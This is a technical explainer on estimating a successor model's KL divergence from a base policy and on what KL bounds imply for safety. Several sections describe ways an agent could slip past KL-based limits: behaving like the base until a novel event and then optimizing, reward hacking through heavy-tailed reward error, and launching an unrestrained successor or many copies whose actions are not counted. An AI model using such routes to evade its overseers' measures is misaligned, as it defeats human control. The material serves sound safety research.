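# Estimating a successor policy's KL divergence from its base distribution by sampling

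## What is a successor's divergence from its base, and why estimate it by sampling?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and AI researchers now use it to compare a model with the model it came from. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, so a trusted model and a later one made from it are two distributions over the same outputs. The trusted distribution is the base, π₀, and the later one is the successor, π. Researchers also call each of them a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs or actions.

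Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for models of practical size, because it is defined as a sum over every possible text. People instead estimate it from a sample of the successor's outputs.

### Where successors come from

The most familiar successor is a fine-tuned language model. Developers first train a network to predict text and then train it further towards some goal, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. They commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model they had before this further training. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) say the penalty keeps the text fluent and prevents over-optimization, where the model scores well on an imperfect reward without doing what people wanted.

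Measuring the divergence can also help predict forgetting. In the experiments of *RL's Razor* (2025), the divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on the new task predicted how much of its earlier ability the model lost. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks, but it estimated the divergence from only 100 examples.

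Sometimes an AI agent builds the successor. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and no research advice. In 104 hours the agents raised its score on six development tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the vendor's own instruction-tuned version. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) comes closer to a model making its own replacement. A 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights, with no training run, and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 unseen problems. Without a training run there is no KL penalty, so anyone who wants to know how far such a successor has moved from its base has to measure it afterwards. Benchmark scores don't measure this distance, since two models can score alike and still write very different things.

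### Mild optimization and the successor problem

One line of safety research uses the divergence to study mild optimization, in which agents limit how hard they pursue a goal. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops, without trying to make success still more probable. A satisficer, the seemingly obvious design for this, accepts any plan above some threshold, including extreme plans and the plan of replacing itself with a maximizer.

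Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizing expected utility in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the base's probability, and samples from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base. With f = 0.1, the expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from using the base. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, restates Taylor's companion result that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy that respects the same cap.

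A quantilizer may be able to build another agent. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer is unlikely to delegate to a maximizer if its base distribution treats doing so as bizarre. But staff at AI companies train new models every day, so a base fitted to their work would give model-building an ordinary probability. The cap also covers only the act of building, not the new agent's actions, which follow their own distribution. By the standard in *Mild optimization*, building a hard optimizer should not count as mild even when it takes little effort, although building an equally mild agent might. To meet this standard, a parent needs evidence of how the successor's outputs compare with the base that made the parent mild.

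In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that "tile": an agent builds a successor like itself, which builds another, and the first needs grounds to trust the whole line. Their agents act only on what they can prove. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a parent cannot prove this of a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The wiki entry *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that reason with probabilities and sketch tiling results for expected-utility maximizers. An estimated divergence is also probabilistic, since it gives statistical evidence about a successor's outputs without proving anything about how the successor reasons.

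### The definition, with three outputs

The KL divergence of the successor from the base is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The logarithm is the natural one, which makes the unit the nat (about 1.44 bits). The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio of the output, L(y). It is positive when the successor produces y more often than the base does and negative when it produces y less often. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the successor's own outputs.

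Suppose only three outputs exist.

| Output | Base π₀ | Successor π | Ratio π/π₀ | Log-ratio L | π × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.555 |

The last column adds up to 0.347 nats. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. McDougall (2022), in *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, interprets the log-ratio as evidence. An observer who does not know which model is running should shift the odds by a factor of four towards the successor after seeing output C, and by a factor of two towards the base after seeing output A. The divergence is the average evidence per output when the successor is the source, which is half a bit here.

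The order of the two arguments matters. Swapping them in this example changes the result only modestly, to KL(π₀‖π) = 0.277, but the difference can be infinite. A quantilizer with f = 0.4 that ranks C first, B second and A last keeps B and C and never produces A. Its KL(π‖π₀) is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite because the quantilizer gives zero probability to A, which the base often produces.

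Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain why safety work favours the successor-first order, KL(π‖π₀). This divergence is large when the base gives an action a tiny probability and the successor does not, even if measures based on differences in probability stay small. *Retaining by Doing* uses the reverse order because forgetting concerns things the base did and the successor no longer does. KL figures from the safety and forgetting literatures are therefore not interchangeable.

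The quantilizer's divergence has a simple ceiling. No output is more than 1/f times as likely as under the base, so no log-ratio exceeds log(1/f), and neither can their average:

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ log(1/f).

The divergence equals its ceiling when the cut falls exactly between outputs, as it did above. With f = 0.2 the cut falls inside B, so the quantilizer keeps all of C and a third of B, and produces B and C half the time each. The divergence is then 1.06 nats, below the ceiling of log 5, or 1.61. A small divergence doesn't cap how much more likely each output can become, because divergence is an average. This limits what a small divergence implies about behaviour.

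It also matters that every generation's divergence is measured from the same base. If a parent keeps the best tenth of the base and its successor keeps the best tenth of the parent by the same ranking, the successor keeps the best hundredth of the base, and the ceiling on divergence from the base doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 nats. Without a cap on how much each output's probability can rise, the divergence can grow faster. Suppose one text has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base, 0.001 under the parent and 0.05 under the successor, while all other texts keep their relative probabilities. The parent is 0.09 nats from the base and the successor is 0.15 nats from the parent, yet the successor is 4.8 nats from the base. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which would limit the total to the sum of the steps, so small divergences between generations do not guarantee a small divergence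 from the base.

### From whole texts to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far (the prefix), and picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, including that of the marker that ends the text. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a text's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Hold a prefix fixed and average the next token's log-ratio over the successor's possible choices, and the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. This gives the chain rule:

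KL(π‖π₀) = the average, over texts y from π, of Σₙ KL(π(· | y₍<n₎) ‖ π₀(· | y₍<n₎)),

where y₍<n₎ is the prefix before token n. Cohen and colleagues state the same rule for agents: the divergence over a lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each time step.

The prefixes have to come from the successor. Suppose every text opens with "yes" or "no", and the base opens with "no" 10% of the time and the successor 50%. After "no" the two models diverge by a further 2 nats, and after "yes" they don't diverge at all. The first token contributes 0.51 nats and the rest contributes half of 2, for a total of 1.51. Sampling prefixes from the base would give 0.71, because only 10% of its texts open with "no". Prefixes from the base are right for questions about the base's own outputs. For example, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an earlier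 task by the token-level divergence along prefixes from the old policy.

Small divergences per token add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token text has a divergence of 10 nats, the maximum for a quantilizer that keeps the best one in 22,000 whole texts. A reported divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per output. Divergence also adds up when an agent quantilizes each of its actions separately. If it keeps the top fraction f each time, the maximum over n actions is n times log(1/f). MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

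### Why the exact sum is out of reach

Finding the probability of any one text takes little compute. Both models process the text once, and each outputs a probability for every token in it. But there are too many texts to do this for all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 20 tokens, and the definition sets no limit on length.

A sum with that many terms can still be computed efficiently for some simple models. Amini and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for deterministic finite-state automata, machines that move among a fixed number of internal states as they emit symbols. They also cite a 2008 proof by Cortes and colleagues that the computation is hard for non-deterministic automata, where several paths through the states can yield the same string. An efficient exact algorithm is unlikely for a neural network, because its next-token probabilities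 can depend on the entire prefix.

The divergence depends on the prompt, because each prompt gives a different pair of distributions. Amini and colleagues describe the usual practice of averaging the divergence over a collection of prompts. A successor that diverges from the base by 100 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and not at all on the rest, averages 0.1 nats. Cohen and colleagues define their constraint more strictly, as the maximum over everything the agent might observe. Their definition is better for safety, but sampling prompts can't establish that maximum, because an untried prompt could have a higher divergence.

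### What an estimate from a sample is

The KL divergence is an average over the successor's outputs, so we can estimate it by drawing some outputs and averaging their log-ratios. This method is called the Monte Carlo estimator. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown number from a sample. Its bias is the difference between its average guess over all possible samples and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. The square root of the variance, called the standard error, measures the typical scatter of the guesses in the original unit, here nats.

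Amini and colleagues show that the Monte Carlo estimator is unbiased and that its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by the number of samples. In the three-output example, a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.89 nats. With 100 samples the standard error is 0.089 nats, so a typical estimate falls between about 0.26 and 0.44, compared with the true value of 0.347. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. With only four samples, the estimate is negative about one time in six, although the true divergence can't be. Other per-sample formulas never give negative estimates, but their errors can be larger.

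A safety case needs an upper confidence bound on the divergence as well as an estimate. A 95% upper bound is computed from the sample by a rule that gives a number at or above the true divergence in at least 95% of the samples one might draw. The textbook rule adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives about 0.49 nats in the example. This rule assumes that estimates from different samples follow a bell curve and that their spread can be estimated reliably from one sample. Rare outputs with huge log-ratios can make both assumptions false.

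### Two kinds of access

This method requires log-probabilities from both models. An evaluator who has both sets of weights can easily draw a text from the successor, compute its log-probability under each model, and subtract the base's value from the successor's. However, the successor's log-probabilities must describe the distribution that produced the samples. Many systems sharpen the next-token probabilities or cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, so log-probabilities read before that step describe a different policy from the one sampled.

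In the second situation the evaluator can only draw samples, for example because a company serves the model through an interface that returns only text. This can also happen with open weights if the output of interest is a final answer that follows long reasoning. The answer's probability is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many to enumerate. In both cases the evaluator cannot compute the log-ratio for even one output. With only the three outputs A, B and C, the evaluator could estimate their probabilities by counting how often each appears in a few hundred draws from each model. Counting fails for long texts because they almost never repeat. A text with base probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ turns up about once in 10⁴³ draws.

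Sometimes an evaluator can sample from the successor but can read log-probabilities only from the base. The evaluator can still average −log π₀(y) over the successor's outputs. That average equals the KL divergence plus the successor's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Entropy is never negative for discrete outputs such as texts, so the average is at least as large as the divergence. It can be much larger, as in the three-output example, where the average is 1.44 nats and the divergence is 0.347. The gap grows with every token for which the successor gives substantial probability to more than one option.

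## What would a known bound on the divergence say about the successor's behaviour?

An evaluator usually wants to know how often the successor will do something terrible that the base almost never does. An exact value for the divergence would give a ceiling on that frequency, but the ceiling is high for rare events.

### How likely can a rare event become?

Call any set of outputs an event, for example all texts that leak a user's passwords. The base produces the event with probability a₀ and the successor with probability a. Now forget everything about each output except whether it belongs to the event. Discarding detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the divergence that remains is no larger than the original:

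a · log(a/a₀) + (1 − a) · log[(1 − a)/(1 − a₀)] ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

Expanding the logarithms on the left gives a · log(1/a₀), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. A coin's entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives the event bound:

a ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/a₀).

If an event has a one-in-a-million probability a₀ under the base distribution, log(1/a₀) is 13.8. A divergence of 5 nats then limits the event's probability under the successor to 5.69/13.8, or about 41%. A ratio bound of e⁵, under which no output becomes more than 148 times as likely, would limit it to 148 in a million, or about 0.015%.

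The 41% bound is tight. A successor that makes every output in the event about 411,000 times as likely, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor, has a divergence of exactly 5 nats and produces the event 41% of the time. Choosing a rarer event lowers the bound only a little, because the bound depends on a₀ only through its logarithm. For a one-in-a-billion event the bound is still 27%, whereas the ratio bound falls by a factor of a thousand.

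| Divergence (nats) | Event bound | Exact maximum | Maximum if no ratio exceeds e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.16% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

All the figures are for a one-in-a-million event. At small divergences, the log 2 term dominates the event bound and makes the simple formula too pessimistic, so the exact maximum from the two-part inequality is the better choice.

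The table also shows how accurate an estimate of the divergence must be. To guarantee that the successor produces the event less than 1% of the time, the evaluator must know that the divergence is below 0.082 nats. To guarantee less than 0.1%, it must be below 0.006 nats. Over a 1,000-token text, 0.082 nats averages 0.00008 nats per token. In the three-output example, 100 samples gave a standard error of 0.089 nats, which is larger than the 0.082-nat bound itself. If the log-ratios varied as much as in that example, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the bound, or 0.0082 nats, would take about 12,000 samples.

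These figures are for one output. At 0.01 nats per output, a successor that writes 10,000 independent outputs could produce the event about 16 times on average, while the base would produce it 0.01 times on average.

Bounds on other common measures constrain the successor less well than a bound on KL divergence. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing reward under a cap on this distance raises the probability of only reward-optimal actions, even if its base is perfectly trustworthy. If the KL divergence is finite, the successor cannot do anything that is impossible for the base.

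### Chains of successors

In the earlier example of a text that grows likelier with each generation, the successor's divergence from the base can be arbitrarily large even when both steps are small. Suppose a very long text has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the base, one in ten million under the parent and one in a thousand under the successor. The parent is then 0.1 nats from the base and the successor is 0.008 nats from the parent, but the successor is 1,000 nats from the base.

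Cohen and colleagues give a related example in which one of the divergences is measured in the opposite direction. A trusted person never takes a certain action. The base, a model of that person, takes it 1% of the time, and the successor copies the base. The successor's divergence from the base is zero and the person's divergence from the base is 0.01 nats, yet the successor's divergence from the person is infinite. They chose this setup because training a model to imitate someone makes KL(person‖model) small but does not control KL(model‖person). The example applies to any successor whose base is an imitation, although, unlike the long-text example, it does not strictly show the triangle inequality failing for two steps in the same direction.

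Bounds on the probability ratio combine across generations more simply than bounds on the divergence. If the parent makes no output more than R₁ times as likely as the base does, and the successor makes none more than R₂ times as likely as the parent does, then the successor makes no output more than R₁R₂ times as likely as the base does. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base stays at or below 1% if the total ratio is at most 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, which allows 92 generations at 0.1 each.

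A ratio bound on the parent also makes it possible to bound the successor's KL divergence from the base. This divergence equals the successor's divergence from the parent plus the average log-ratio of parent to base probability over the successor's outputs. The ratio bound limits every term in that average. So if the parent is a quantilizer with f = 0.1 and the successor is 1 nat from it, the successor is at most 1 + log 10, or 3.3 nats, from the base.

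### When the base is only a model of trusted people

So far we have assumed that the base is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a network trained to predict what people write, and it is the people we trust. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns the gap between the network and the people it predicts.

Their base is a Solomonoff inductor, an idealized imitator that considers every computable process that might have generated the human actions it has seen. It gives each process a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. The agent maximizes some utility function, and the theorem applies once an event E happens for the first time. For any target below the best achievable utility, some policy exceeds the target while staying within a fixed divergence, Δ bits, of the imitator. Δ depends on the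 lengths of the shortest programs for the utility function, the event and one number related to the target, plus a constant for the code of a search procedure.

The proof edits programs. Take any program that predicts the humans, and write a second one that behaves identically until E occurs and from then on acts as an optimizer. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. Since E has never occurred, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can separate them. When E does occur, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of the optimizer's actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizer itself gives it. The optimizer's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · log 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which is also true but about twice as loose.)

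The inequality in the proof holds for every sequence of actions, so it bounds the probability ratio as well as the KL divergence. Replacing the KL limit with a ratio cap of 2^Δ or more would therefore not exclude the optimizer, and a quantilizer built on such an imitator has the same weakness. A ratio cap protects against a successor that exaggerates the rare behaviour of a good base, but it doesn't help if the base gives too much probability to behaviour that the people would never show.

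More training data hardly helps either. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching the trillionth time step, for example, is a simple event because that step has a short description. An agent can also imitate the base until something new happens. By the chain rule, imitation adds nothing to the divergence, so the agent can then use all the divergence the bound allows. An evaluator who sampled only familiar situations would measure a divergence of zero.

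If Δ were 1,000 bits, the optimizer would diverge from the base distribution by at most 693 nats over the agent's lifetime, so a limit of 693 nats would not rule it out. An agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token reaches that total in 69,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the divergence that near-optimal behaviour requires, so it does not show that a lifetime limit of 5 nats would allow such behaviour. It also concerns an algorithm that nobody can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make us wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

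### The silent teacher

They also tried a real model, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base, an open language model then close to the state of the art. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

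The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune. The agent ignored it once it found a high-scoring strategy, and a heavier penalty kept it from learning anything. So Cohen and colleagues built a limit on the divergence over the whole episode into the network, which enforced it by mixing the agent's next-token distribution with Mixtral's. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

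The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5 every time. With a bound of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a run of empty lines, Mixtral itself gave a high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence.

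GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It picked the base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. It rated the base model as more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs. Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. Divergence per token was therefore a poor guide to how strange the conversation looked.

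The event bound implies that if a successor nearly always shows some behaviour and its divergence from the base is 10 nats, the base must show that behaviour at least about once in e¹⁰, or 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model trained to imitate them. They did not search the data, so this is a guess. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves one part of the theory untested, because silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it is optimal. Still, many people would not call 10 nats a large divergence for a whole conversation, and here it was enough to ruin the conversation.

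### A base that asks for help

One proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the base to a pessimistic imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. If one model gives two actions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 40% of the time.

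If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The successor's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so an upper bound on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator. A successor with a finite divergence therefore can't take an action that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking.

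The true demonstrator stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true model. Nobody knows that weight, so *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends estimating it and setting α a few orders of magnitude lower. A smaller α admits more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests are guaranteed to become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But a request rate of t^−0.34 would meet this guarantee while still being about 1% after a million steps, and the total number of requests would have no limit.

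The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator or approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards a good approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. They also expect any such limit to hold back superhuman performance.

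### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Even with a perfect base, the event bound limits only how often something happens, while an average also depends on how extreme it is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an agent trained on a reward U that is the sum of true utility V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

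They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^−sx for every s > 0. Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution, and any positive M and ε, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose divergence from the first is less than ε. To construct it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is roughly c/t times the log of one over the original tail probability. Because the tail is heavy, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

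For example, suppose the base's reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1, so that its average is 1.5. A successor whose reward exceeds one billion once in a million outputs, and which otherwise matches the base, has an average reward of about 1,500 and a divergence of only 0.00005 nats. A bound of e⁵ on the ratio of the successor's probabilities to the base's would allow a divergence of up to 5 nats, but it would limit the average reward to 7.9.

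Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward, a divergence close to zero and no more utility than the base. This holds even if error and utility are not independent, but the reassuring result does assume independence. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit. Without independence, light tails and an unbiased error are not enough, because the error may be large only for responses of middling utility, and selecting hard for reward then picks out those responses.

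Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would rate highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model but gain only 0.026 in average reward, which would be a very inefficient way to hack the reward. They expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes, such as trading profits.

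Even then, training may not find the pathological policies, which are one kind of high-scoring policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. A reader of their post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that a model would have to try the extreme outputs in training to learn them, and that such outliers would be easy to catch. In response, Kwa and colleagues changed the post to say that distinguishing these policies from the base by watching their actions is "difficult" rather than impossible. The remaining worry is that future agents could work out an extreme strategy without having tried it in training. The objection is less reassuring for an evaluator who samples a finished successor, since in the example above a thousand samples would miss the extreme outputs 99.9% of the time.

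The same post names two ways out. One is a reward with bounded or light tails, which distorts the goal if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. The other is a cap on how much more likely any action can become, as in a quantilizer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study something between a KL limit and a cap. The Rényi divergence of order α is

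D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log of the average of (π/π₀)^(α−1) under the successor.

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the log of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. At order 2, a limit of 5 nats keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, compared with 41% for the same limit on KL and 0.015% for the same limit on the log ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit at any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite if the reward's tail under the base distribution falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. Their theorem does not cover power-law tails such as x⁻³, but at order 2 an elementary inequality keeps the average finite for any reward with finite variance under the base distribution. Their bound also stays above zero when the divergence is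 zero, so it rules out unbounded average rewards but is not much use for bounding small ones.

They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to powers of up to 10 to create heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training first rose and then collapsed. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a model attacked a reward model with nonsense tokens. However, they gave every order the same penalty weight. Since a higher order never gives a smaller divergence, the higher-order runs also had a heavier penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

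### Objectives that score only outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a similar worry without relying on heavy tails. In its model, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and depend only on outcomes, and the agent knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. The paper gives a lower bound on how many bits about the true reward the stand-in must contain for the result to be safe. This bound is the product of two numbers. The first grows as an arbitrary objective's typical score approaches zero. The second is one over the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome.

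The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.001 for arbitrary objectives and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given outcome, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which could fit in a modest set of human judgements. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with perhaps terabytes needed to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. They also assume that rewards for different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one from another. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number to specify may still be just as large.

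Their third theorem is more relevant to a KL limit. They penalize the agent for diverging from a base made of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the reward. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some stand-in reward and some strength of penalty for which the agent does better than that base. They call this Goldilocks' law and list staying close to a base policy among the ways to reduce the risk. But the theorem only proves that such a reward and penalty exist. It doesn't identify the right penalty or give a number of nats below which an agent is safe, and the base it uses is very unlike a trained language model.

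Translating a divergence bound into expected harm also requires a scale for harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes one with two reference points: the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. An agent is more catastrophic the further its expected performance falls from the first towards the second. Suppose a successor normally leaves the world at the first point, and an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base would take it to the second. A divergence of 5 nats then allows an expected fall of up to 41% of the distance, while a bound of e⁵ on the ratio of successor to base probabilities allows up to 0.015%.

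### Building a successor as one cheap action

A KL limit has the same gap as a quantilizer's cap. It covers the act of building a new agent but not what that agent does, and building the agent can require only a small divergence from the base distribution.

Suppose the base starts an unrestrained training run in 1% of the situations where it could. If a parent always starts one, that adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to its divergence from the base, and adds it only once. If the base is a model of staff at an AI company and starts such a run 10% of the time, the added divergence is 2.3 nats. A parent identical to the base has zero divergence but still starts such a run 1% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

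Cohen and colleagues use a definition that sums the divergence over the agent's own actions and treats everything else that happens as an observation. The new agent's behaviour counts as an observation, so the parent's divergence is the same whether the new agent fixes bugs or steals passwords. As with the silent teacher, most or all of the divergence comes at the start, but the teacher's later silence still added a little to its total, while the new agent's actions add nothing to the parent's.

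An evaluator therefore has to sample outputs from the new agent itself and compare them with the original base, and repeat this if that agent builds another. The number of outputs matters here too, because a parent can start many copies with one command. If 1,000 copies write ten outputs each, at 0.01 nats per output, the one-in-a-million event could again happen about 16 times, but only the command would count toward the parent's own divergence.

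## How do the standard estimators work, and how large are their errors?

The Monte Carlo estimator averages the log-ratios of sampled outputs. Two other formulas have the same or nearly the same average and often scatter much less. The names k1, k2 and k3 come from *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post by the lead author of the paper on PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. All three formulas use the inverse ratio r(y) = π₀(y)/π(y):

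k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

### Where the noise in k1 comes from

The first formula, k1, is the log-ratio. Its expected value is the divergence by definition, so it is unbiased. But Schulman points out that it is negative for about half the samples. The average is accurate only after the positive and negative values have largely cancelled.

To see how much cancelling that takes, write r = 1 + ε, where ε is small if the two models nearly agree about an output. Expanding the logarithm gives

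k1 = −ε + ε²/2 − ε³/3 + …

Over the successor's outputs, r averages to 1, so ε averages to 0 and the first term adds nothing to the divergence. For any single output, though, the first term is the largest. If ε is around 0.1, the first term is about 0.1 and the second, whose average is roughly the divergence, is about 0.005.

Squaring the logarithm removes the first term, since k2 = ε²/2 − ε³/2 + …. Schulman had already used k2 in his code and wrote the post to explain why it works. His explanation uses f-divergences, which average a convex function f of r over the successor's outputs. When two distributions are close, all f-divergences with the same second derivative f″(1) agree to second order. The KL divergence has f(x) = −log x and k2 has f(x) = ½(log x)², and both have f″(1) = 1. Strictly, ½(log x)² is not convex above x = e, but the argument depends only on its shape near 1. The third-order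 terms differ, so k2 is biased.

Schulman's third formula adds a control variate to k1, meaning a quantity with a known average that tends to rise when the estimator falls. He uses r − 1, whose average is zero because π(y) · π₀(y)/π(y) = π₀(y) and the base's probabilities sum to 1. So k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any fixed coefficient λ. Setting λ = 1 gives k3 and cancels the −ε exactly, which leaves k3 = ε²/2 − ε³/3 + …. This choice also prevents negative values, because k3 = (r − 1) − log r, and the line x − 1 touches the curve log x at x = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

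In the three-output example from earlier, the formulas give these values:

| Output | Successor π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.961 | 0.636 |
| Average under π | | 1 | 0.347 | 0.456 | 0.347 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.725 | 0.890 | 0.422 | 0.265 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true divergence of 0.347 nats, but k3's standard deviation is less than a third of k1's. Nine outputs scored with k3 therefore estimate the divergence about as precisely as 100 scored with k1.

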